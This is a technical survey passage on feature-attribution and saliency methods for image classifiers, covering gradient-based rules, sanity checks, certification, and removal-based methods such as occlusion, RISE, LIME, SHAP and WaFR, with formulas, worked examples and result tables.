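Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values (a feature's average effect on the score over all orders in which features can be added). It assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough, a condition that ordinary neural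 networks satisfy.

An Integrated Gradients map can't always show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Suppose the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$. Integrated Gradients then assigns pixel $i$ the value $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the pixel's value in the baseline image. Let $x'_i = 0$, $x_i = 0.5$ and the difference in $g_i$ be 0.4. Brightening the pixel raises the score in a classifier where $g_i$ keeps rising beyond 0.5, but lowers it in one where $g_i$ peaks at 0.5. Both maps assign the pixel 0.4, so anyone who has only the map must make the same prediction for both classifiers and will be wrong about one of them.

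This is a worst case over all the models in the class, and it leaves open how often trained classifiers behave this way. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, and the gradient does show how small changes to the input affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than a general-purpose map.

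### Rewriting the backward rules

The other group of methods uses a single image and changes the backward pass. Suppose a rectifier received the input $z$ in the forward pass and receives the value $r$ from the layer above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $r$ on if $z$ was positive. Deconvolution, an early alternative, ignores $z$ and passes $r$ on if $r$ is positive. Guided backpropagation passes $r$ on only if both $z$ and $r$ are positive.

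| Input $z$ | Value from above $r$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping negative values gives sharp maps with clear outlines but doesn't fix saturation. If a network computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ as $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, its one rectifier is off at $(1, 1)$, so guided backpropagation assigns zero to both pixels, as the gradient does.

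Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, changes what happens at the weights. It starts from the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each share again until it reaches the pixels. Let $a_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$ above, so that $a_i w_{ij}$ is its contribution to $j$. The simplest rule divides the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions. On a network of rectifiers without bias terms, this gives the gradient multiplied by the image. To reduce the noise, a popular variant treats positive and negative contributions separately:

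$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where $(u)^+$ is the positive part of $u$ and $(u)^-$ the size of its negative part. Suppose a neuron with relevance 3 has three inputs, which contribute 3, 1 and −1.

| Rule | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −1 |
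|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proportion | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 |

Every row adds up to 3, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. But LRP applies its rules to each layer separately, so its maps can depend on how a network implements a function. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two small networks that have identical outputs for every input but different LRP maps.

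### Randomising the classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down, and compared each new map with the original. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they did this in 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Such a network classifies new images at chance level, so a map that explains what a classifier has learned should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels.

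The gradient map changed in both tests. The guided backpropagation map barely changed, however many layers were randomised. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only when the comparison included the signs. Without signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in the example image was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The outline comes from multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$, which copies the image into the map whatever the gradient is.

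"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the unresponsive methods to an edge detector, which finds outlines without any classifier. A network with one 3 by 3 filter, followed by rectifiers and a sum, shows how a backward pass can act as an edge detector. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby rectifiers are on. In an area of uniform brightness, they are all on or all off, so the map is flat. The map changes only at edges, where some rectifiers are on and others are off.

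Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug that had kept the method's maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. With correct code, the maps still did not depend on the last layers. Sixt et al. extended the test to other methods, and LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ also failed.

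They also proved why this happens for that rule. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by this matrix gives $c$ times the number $\gamma \cdot v$, and rescaling the map for display removes that number. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each sends two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in the layer below. After five layers, relevance that starts as $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.502, 0.498)$, and relevance that starts as $(0, 1)$ becomes $(0.498, 0.502)$. If the two starting points belong to different classes, their maps are almost the same.

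On VGG-16, a convolutional network, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were practically indistinguishable. Across 200 images, the methods that converge in this way gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one. The gradient does not converge because its matrices have negative entries. DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues that lets positive and negative relevance mix, does not converge either, but it did when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing. A common compromise applies the simple proportional rule in the last, fully connected layers and the positive rule below them. On VGG-16 this changed how bright each area was but not the details inside it, and on ResNet50 it did not solve the problem.

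### Replies to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the test images. A handwritten digit on an empty background is the only thing a map could highlight, so the maps for a trained and a random network can agree even if the method is not at fault. They built tasks in which the right answer differs from the obvious one. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random network.

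This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. It doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because training on a new task can change the early layers, which these maps do reflect. Yona and Greenfeld also show only example maps, and they conclude only that passing the test is too weak a requirement to rank methods by.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend LRP more directly. Five of the six had helped introduce it. They argue that top-down randomisation tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so neurons with large activations still contribute strongly and we should expect some similarity between the maps. They also found that the test ranks methods differently from tests that measure how the score changes when the highlighted pixels are removed. This shows that the two kinds of test measure different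 things, but not that a map is specific to one class.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept the results but reinterpret the maps. In a network with one hidden layer, the rectifiers switch off all neurons whose weights point away from the image. If the backward rule then removes the negative terms, only weights that point toward the image remain, and they add up to something that resembles it. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that with enough random neurons, the map is approximately the image. They conclude that these maps show which input information the network uses and should not be read as pixel scores. But the theorem also implies that the map for an untrained network is approximately a copy of the image, which is close to the original complaint.

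### Certifying single pixels

A map can also change when the image changes imperceptibly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give individual pixels a guarantee against this. They first reduce a map to two values, 1 for the top $K$% of pixels and 0 for the rest. They then compute this binary map for 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$. If a statistical test shows that a pixel has the same value in more than a share $\tau = 0.75$ of all possible noisy copies, they certify that value. Otherwise the pixel gets no verdict. The certificate holds for every change to the image whose overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is below

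$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The statistical confidence is 99.9%.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original map. The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 of them by $1/255$ is a change of length 1.5, fifteen times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover this invisible change, which moved the linear classifier's logit by 5.9.

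Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. Among maps computed at the pixels, the removal method RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and LRP came second, while the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients had almost none. To check whether certified pixels were in the right place, they joined four photographs of different classes in a square and counted how many of the pixels certified as important for a class fell in that class's photograph. For $K = 10$, LRP and RISE were nearly perfect, so their maps must depend on the class. A stable map can still be uninformative. When computed only as far back as the last convolutional layer, gradient maps on ResNet-18 had high certification rates because they formed an almost constant grid, and they located the right photograph no better than chance.

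Computing each certified map requires 100 ordinary maps. At the speeds Muzellec and colleagues measured, this takes under a second per image for the gradient and more than ten minutes for RISE. Anani and colleagues used only 100 images because of the computation required.

### Pixel-level propagation in 2026

Recent work has adapted these backward rules to vision transformers. *DAVE* treats the attention weights and normalisation statistics as constants during the backward pass to leave out the effect of changes in the weights. *Playing the Network Backward* puts several such rules into one framework and compares them.

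The framework treats the backward pass as a game in which two players start at the output and move towards the pixels, one neuron at a time. A negative weight in the network passes the turn to the other player. Each pixel's value in the map is the weight that arrives there on one player's turns minus the weight that arrives on the other's. One set of moves gives the gradient, and another gives LRP for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A temperature parameter controls how widely the players spread their moves. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary LRP, and lower temperatures concentrate the map on the strongest routes.

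*Playing the Network Backward* tuned every method's settings for the best localisation on 50 images, then tested them on 565 others with ViT-B/16. AttnLRP is an earlier version of LRP for transformers, and LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions.

| Method | Share of map inside the object (higher is better) | Score left while removing the top 20% of pixels (lower is better) | Largest change under noise (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
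|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| Game, temperature 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 | 0.10 |
| Game, adjusted for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.17 |

The adjusted game placed more of the map on the object than any earlier method in the comparison, including *DAVE*. It did worse on the removal measure than it did at temperature 1, so the best-looking map is less faithful by that measure than several others. Averaging over 50 transformed images, the step it shares with *DAVE*, removed the patch grid. At temperature 1, averaging raised the share of the map inside the object only from 0.509 to 0.520, worsened the removal measure from 6.97 to 7.72, and took 4.93 seconds instead of 0.10.

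The paper also repeated the randomisation test. After all the weights of ViT-B/16 were randomised, the map at temperature 1 still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of all the methods, even though the routes through the network had changed almost completely. The backward calculation therefore depends on the weights, but summing the routes into one value per pixel removes much of that dependence.

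Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, follow the gradient for many steps. Their method repeatedly changes the image to lower the logit of the class,

$$\bar x \leftarrow \bar x - \eta\, \frac{\nabla z_c(\bar x)}{\max |\nabla z_c(\bar x)|}, \qquad \eta = \tfrac{1}{255},$$

and after 500 steps the map is the size of the total change at each pixel. This is an adversarial perturbation used as an explanation. It needs 500 forward and backward passes, and a blur with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels then removes most of the fine detail.

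Zhang and Günther report maps similar to or better than those of competing methods, but their most useful result concerns Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map, often a 7 by 7 grid, to the size of the image, which assumes that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. When they applied their procedure to single cells of ResNet101, some cells depended on a small part, such as a bear's ear, and others on most of the body and the background. An enlarged map can therefore place importance on the wrong pixels even when its values are right for the grid.

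## Removing pixels and watching the score

The simplest removal method covers part of the image with a plain square. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. A network can therefore respond strongly to part of an image that has little effect on its prediction.

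This method is known as occlusion. For a square $Q$ it computes

$$\Delta(Q) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\bar Q}),$$

where $x_{\bar Q}$ keeps everything outside $Q$. If the image is $L$ pixels wide and the squares are $w$ pixels wide and do not overlap, this takes $1 + (L/w)^2$ forward passes. That is 50 passes for a 224-pixel image and 32-pixel squares. Overlapping squares give a smoother map. A 64-pixel square that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 21 positions along each side, or 441 in total. But each value still describes the removal of 64 by 64 pixels at once.

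Occlusion also removes only one region at a time, so it gives both pixels zero in the two-pixel classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where either pixel alone is enough for the full score. Finding such redundant evidence requires removing regions together.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, run the classifier on $N$ randomly masked copies of the image. Each pixel's value is an average of the resulting class probabilities, weighted by how much of the pixel each mask $m^{(j)}$ keeps:

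$$s_i = \frac{1}{N\, \mathbb{E}[m_i]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f_c\big(\Phi(x, m^{(j)})\big)\, m^{(j)}_i.$$

If masks contain only zeros and ones, this estimates the mean score over the masks that keep pixel $i$. The two-pixel classifier gives a score of 1 whenever either pixel is kept, so both pixels get the value 1. A third pixel that the classifier ignores would get the mean score over all masks, which is 0.75. A RISE value therefore doesn't measure a pixel's effect on the score, and only the differences between values are informative.

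RISE makes each mask by filling a 7 by 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to slightly more than the image size, and cropping it at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also assigned some probability to "cow", and the map for that class highlighted the only black sheep.

### Superpixels and a linear fit

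LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. It then greys out random sets of them. Let $z$ be a list of $d$ zeros and ones recording which of the $d$ superpixels a masked image keeps. LIME fits one weight per superpixel by minimising

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi\big(z^{(j)}\big) \left( f_c\big(x^{(j)}\big) - w \cdot z^{(j)} \right)^2,$$

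where $x^{(j)}$ is the masked image for $z^{(j)}$ and $\pi$ gives more influence to images close to the original. To keep the explanation short, it allows only a limited number of non-zero weights, such as ten. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists the software's defaults as 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images. In 2016, an explanation for Google's Inception network took Ribeiro and colleagues around ten minutes.

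"Why Should I Trust You?" also gives an example that no choice of superpixels can explain. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on the colour of the whole image, so the presence or absence of any one patch does little to explain the label.

### The Shapley value

LIME's weighting $\pi$ is a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weighting that makes the fitted weights equal to Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the $d$ regions of the image. Starting from an image that is all fill, one adds the regions in some order and credits each with the change in score when it arrives. The Shapley value of region $i$ is its average credit over all orders:

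$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \Big[ f_c\big(x_{S \cup \{i\}}\big) - f_c(x_S) \Big].$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of regions that leave out $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ arrive before $i$. The two-pixel classifier $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ has only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to pixel 1 | Credit to pixel 2 |
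|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1, then pixel 2 | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0$ |
| Pixel 2, then pixel 1 | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 1$ |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the classifier $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which needs both pixels, the second pixel added gets all the credit, so each pixel's average is again 1/2. The Shapley value credits the redundant evidence that occlusion misses, but like Integrated Gradients it cannot distinguish redundant pixels from pixels that are both necessary.

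Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The values must add up to the score minus what the fill alone scores, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also asked people to divide the credit for a sickness score that is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. People's answers were much closer to the Shapley values, which are 1 for each symptom, than to the other methods' values. The rule is therefore intuitive, but a value of 1 doesn't show that either symptom alone would give a score of 5.

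Computing the sum exactly takes $2^d$ forward passes, which for a 7 by 7 grid is the 18,000-year calculation from the first section. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples sets of regions and fits a linear model in which a set $S$ has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\, |S|\, (d - |S|)}.$$

With 49 regions, the sets that keep one region have a total weight of 1, and so do the sets that keep 48. The sets that keep 24 have a total weight of only 0.08. KernelSHAP therefore relies heavily on nearly intact and nearly empty images, and the choice of fill matters a great deal for the nearly empty ones.

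The table compares the four methods. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) used the listed numbers of passes for 224-pixel images.

| Method | What it removes in one pass | What the map records | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One square | Drop in the score | 50 |
| RISE | About half of a 7 by 7 grid, with soft edges | Mean score when the pixel is kept | 4,000 or 8,000 |
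| LIME | A random set of superpixels | Weight in a local linear fit | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | A random set of superpixels | Estimated Shapley value | 1,002 |

### Why single pixels are out of reach

These formulas allow a region to be a single pixel, but sampling error makes a single pixel's effect hard to estimate. Suppose the score is the sum of $d$ effects, each of size $1/d$, and every mask keeps each pixel with probability 1/2. The estimate of one pixel's effect from $N$ masks is the average score over the masks that keep the pixel minus the average over the masks that remove it.

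The other pixels come and go as well, which gives the score a variance of about $1/(4d)$. Each average uses about $N/2$ masks, so the variance of the difference between them is

$$2 \times \frac{1/(4d)}{N/2} = \frac{1}{dN}.$$

The typical error is the square root of this, $1/\sqrt{dN}$. Dividing by the true effect, $1/d$, gives a relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

With 8,000 masks, the relative error (noise divided by effect) is 0.08 for a 7 by 7 grid and 2.5 for 50,176 single pixels. Reducing the single-pixel error to 0.1 would take 5 million forward passes, or 84 minutes per image at a thousand passes per second.

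The error is smaller if only some of the pixels matter, but it is still too large. If $K$ pixels share the whole effect equally, the same calculation gives a relative error of $\sqrt{K/N}$. For an object that covers a tenth of the image, the error with 8,000 masks is 79% of each pixel's effect.

Petsiuk and colleagues give a different reason for using a coarse grid. They say that masking pixels independently allows $2^{HW}$ possible masks and so requires more samples. But in the derivation, the error depends on $d$ and $N$, not on the number of possible masks. They also say that scattered changes to single pixels may act like adversarial perturbations, which more samples would not prevent.

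A linear fit is more efficient than comparing averages because it accounts for the other pixels in each mask. If the score were a sum of separate pixel effects, 50,177 well-chosen masks would determine every effect and the constant term exactly. Occluding one pixel at a time would require no more masks than that. A real classifier's score is not such a sum, so the part of the score that the linear fit doesn't capture acts as noise.

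When Lundberg and Lee computed Shapley values for single pixels, they used handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and 50,000 masks per image. A 224 by 224 image has 64 times as many pixels, so it would need 3.2 million masks to keep the same number per pixel. In *Efficient XAI Techniques*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the time for SHAP at around 27 seconds for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Long computations like these led to FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict the Shapley values.

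### What coarse regions hide

Grids and superpixels lower the error by reducing $d$. The map still has 50,176 values, but most are copies or blends of about fifty measurements. A RISE map is a weighted sum of masks that vary smoothly over cells of 32 pixels, so its detail is no sharper than theirs, although the random offsets make it look finer than a grid. Petsiuk and colleagues also report noisy backgrounds in some maps, especially when an image has objects of different sizes.

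Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how the regions affect LIME. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify scanned documents and explained its predictions several times, with new random masks each time. The deletion score is the area under the class-score curve as one removes regions, starting with the most important. The insertion score is the same area as one adds them back.

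| How LIME divides the page | Rank correlation between runs | Variation the linear fit explains | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Boxes around text and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

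Adding a finer grid to the text boxes made the explanations less stable, as expected from the sampling error. Quickshift, LIME's default according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), was the least stable of all. Even with the text boxes, the linear model explained little more than half of the variation in the score. Much of the classifier's behaviour on masked pages is therefore beyond what LIME can represent.

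Many of these documents carry an identification code that reveals the class, and classifiers learn to use it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. In those 15, LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked the code among the top five regions only 5 times, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merge the small code with the empty page around it. The comparison favours the text boxes because it includes only documents where they ranked the code first. But it shows that a superpixel map can miss a shortcut that appears when the same page is divided differently.

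Superpixels also depend on the quality of the image. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise changes the sizes of the superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant, and that the division into superpixels fails when something partly covers an object. In response, LIMEcraft lets users draw the regions themselves.

### Searching from coarse to fine

If most of the image is irrelevant, only part of it needs to be divided finely. Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), a method by Danese and colleagues, tests large squares first and subdivides only those that affect the score. It replaces each removed pixel with the mean colour of its cell in a 16 by 16 grid, which keeps the coarse content of the image.

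The search first computes the logit of the intact image, then divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid of squares. For each square $Q$ it computes $\Delta(Q)$, as occlusion does. It then splits every square whose $|\Delta(Q)|$ exceeds a quarter of the largest value at that level into four and tests each part. Because it uses the absolute value, it also splits squares whose removal raises the score. The search continues until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or it reaches its limit on forward passes.

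The first level takes 17 passes, one for the intact image and 16 for the squares. Each split adds four. If the search splits at most $k$ squares per level and stops at squares of width $w$, the total is at most

$$17 + 4k\,\ell, \qquad \ell = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{4w} \right\rceil.$$

For an image 8,192 pixels wide, with a final square width of 16 pixels and three splits per level, the search starts with squares 2,048 pixels wide. Reaching 16 pixels takes seven halvings, so the search needs at most $17 + 4 \times 3 \times 7 = 101$ passes. Occlusion with 16-pixel squares would need $1 + 512^2 = 262{,}145$ passes. Doubling the image's width adds at most 12 passes to the search but quadruples the work for occlusion.

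The saving depends on $k$ staying small. Danese and colleagues tested this with artificial scenes in which a network had to detect a checkerboard among other patterns. At 8,192 pixels, WaFR used 188 to 222 passes on average, including 127 for a later step. The formula implies that the search split about 1.4 to 2.4 squares per level. With 16 checkerboards and a classifier that added up their effects, the total rose to 772 passes. In photographs of tumour tissue of the same size, the number of splits grew from 3.3 at the coarsest level to 27.4 at the finest.

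### Regression on the rest of the image

The search leaves large squares unresolved, and WaFR uses the 127 extra passes to rank them. It divides the image into 16 by 16 patches and applies random masks as RISE does, but then fits a linear model to the scores. With 256 unknown effects and 127 masks, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. WaFR chooses among them by assuming that a few simple patterns account for most of the effects. It writes the list of effects as

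$$s = 2\gamma + \Psi^\top \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ describes single patches and $\beta$ describes Haar wavelets, the rows of $\Psi$. Apart from one constant pattern, each wavelet contrasts parts of a square block of patches with each other, such as its left and right halves. The fit penalises the sum of the absolute values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A small area can then use a few entries of $\gamma$, and a large uniform area a few wavelets. Patches often end up tied at zero, so WaFR adds a small multiple of the plain difference of averages to order them.

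In the final map, the small squares with positive effects from the search come first, and everything else follows in the order given by the regression. If the image is no larger than the classifier's normal input, WaFR skips the search and uses 1,023 masks.

On 224-pixel images with ResNet-50, 51 masks with wavelets gave the same insertion score as 127 masks without them. But maps from two different sets of 127 masks had an average rank correlation of only 0.53. WaFR always uses the same random masks, so repeated runs agree, but that agreement does not make the ranking more certain.

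### Results up to billions of pixels

At 224 pixels, where no search takes place, WaFR is good but not best on every measure. PartitionSHAP estimates values related to Shapley values on a hierarchy of regions. It used 5,000 passes, compared with 1,024 for WaFR. The last column gives the share of the map that falls on the photograph of the right class in mosaics of four photographs, with the results for two networks combined.

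| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Share on the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.280 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.627 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.846 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.905 |

RISE has the best insertion score, but its share of 0.280 is barely above the 0.250 of a random map. The share is low largely because RISE gives every pixel a positive value, as in the example of the ignored pixel. In photographs of industrial defects, only 2.1% of the RISE map fell inside the box around the defect, compared with 64.8% for WaFR. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in each map, the figures were 58.5% for RISE and 65.8% for WaFR.

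The search makes the most difference when a small target lies in a large image. In the checkerboard scenes, WaFR's top pixel was inside the target at least 99.5% of the time at every size up to 8,192 pixels. At 8,192 pixels, with about the same number of passes, RISE found the target 25% of the time and HiPe, an earlier hierarchical method, 3.6%. These scenes suit WaFR because each has one compact target. In the tumour photographs, WaFR's top pixel was inside the tumour between 52% and 64% of the time, and two other removal methods were better at ranking tumour pixels above nearby healthy ones.

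The largest images were whole microscope slides of lymph nodes, with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels. WaFR needed a median of 176 forward passes. It ranked a patch of tumour above a nearby patch without tumour with probability 0.949, compared with 0.922 for h-Shap and 0.625 for occlusion. h-Shap also divides squares into four, but computes exact Shapley values for the four parts, which takes $2^4 = 16$ passes per split. On one slide, h-Shap used 27,968 passes and WaFR used 458. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, located tumours better than WaFR.

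The slide maps have far fewer cells than the slides have pixels. The classifier processes each slide in patches 224 pixels wide, and the search goes no finer than a single patch, so the largest slide's map is at most about 495 cells wide. Danese and colleagues also saved time by storing the classifier's features for each patch and reusing them. Without this, WaFR took a median of 16 minutes per slide, while RISE with 4,096 masks took 4.4 hours.

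### When the evidence appears twice

WaFR removes one square at a time to determine where to search, so it has the same problem with redundant evidence as occlusion and may never subdivide the squares that contain that evidence. Danese and colleagues show this with a classifier that responds if at least one copy of a target is present. The search found one of two copies in one scene and one of four in another.

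Random masks sometimes remove all the other copies, so the regression can in principle detect what the search misses, but the signal weakens quickly as the number of copies grows. With two copies, keeping a given copy raises the average score by 1/2, because the other is missing half the time. With four copies, the effect is only 1/8, because the other three are all missing one time in eight. The regression also uses patches 512 pixels wide on an image 8,192 pixels wide, so it cannot give a precise location.

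In further tests with trained networks and two or four copies of the target, WaFR, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. Photographs such as the one of several seals contain such redundancy, so a low value in a removal map does not prove that the classifier ignores that region.

### Masks on wavelets and shearlets

All the methods so far divide the image by location. They cannot separate a harp's strings from the child sitting behind them, since both occupy the same small area. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) instead describes the image as a sum of patterns and removes some of them. The patterns can be wavelets, which come in different sizes and are each confined to one part of the image, or shearlets, which are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few of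 them can describe an edge.

Let $W$ be the transformation that turns an image into the coefficients of these patterns, and $W^{-1}$ the one that turns coefficients back into an image. The method looks for a mask $m$ on the coefficients that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[ p_c\big( W^{-1}( m \odot Wx + (1 - m) \odot u ) \big) \Big] - \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 \lVert W^{-1}(m \odot Wx) \rVert_1,$$

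where the random noise $u$ acts as the fill. The first term keeps the class probability high, the second favours keeping few coefficients, and the third favours an explanation that is mostly black. With wavelets and $\lambda_2 = 0$, this is CartoonX, an earlier method that left large blurred areas in its explanations. One coarse coefficient covers much of the image, so a penalty on the number of coefficients does little to discourage it. Adding the third term removed the blur, and replacing the wavelets with shearlets gave ShearletX, with crisper edges.

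The change of coordinates avoids the artificial edges that an optimiser can create in the image when it can set every pixel of a mask freely. In one of Kolek and colleagues' examples, the mask created an artificial barn in a photograph of a barn, and the classifier recognised the artificial one. This raises the score but doesn't explain why the classifier recognised the original. The usual remedy is to force the mask to be smooth, but a smooth mask cannot pick out fine detail.

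Masking wavelet coefficients instead of pixels can avoid creating new edges. If four pixels in a row all have the value 8, the pixel mask $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ turns them into $(8, 8, 0, 0)$ and creates an edge. In Haar coordinates, the same row has an average of 8 and three differences of zero. A mask on these coordinates can only change the average, so the row stays flat.

Kolek and colleagues prove a general result that masking the wavelet or shearlet coefficients of a continuous image cannot create an edge where there was none. At an edge, the coefficients shrink slowly as the patterns get smaller, and multiplying them by a bounded mask cannot make them shrink more slowly. The theorem requires infinitely fine detail, which digital images lack. For example, if a row of pixels is $(0, 0, 0, 8)$ and the mask removes the finest differences, the result is $(0, 0, 4, 4)$, which has a new edge between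 the second and third pixels.

They therefore also counted the edge pixels that appeared in each explanation but not in the original image, as a share of the original's edge pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, this share was extremely high for unconstrained pixel masks and almost zero for smooth pixel masks. ShearletX added slightly more edges than smooth masks, but few that a person would notice. It also kept more class probability for the amount of image information retained, which is unsurprising because its objective rewards much the same thing. The examples are more informative, since ShearletX isolated the harp from the child, which suggests that the network did not need the player to recognise the instrument.

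ShearletX takes 300 optimisation steps to find a mask and requires access to the classifier's gradients. In practice, it is about five times slower than finding a smooth pixel mask. Its output is a partial copy of the image, sometimes with altered colours, and does not rank the pixels by importance.

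## What replaces a removed pixel, and how maps are scored by removal

Removal methods replace pixels with new values, which the classifier processes as part of the image. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green fill, which may look like grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Any change in the score therefore reflects both the loss of the old evidence and the effect of the replacement.

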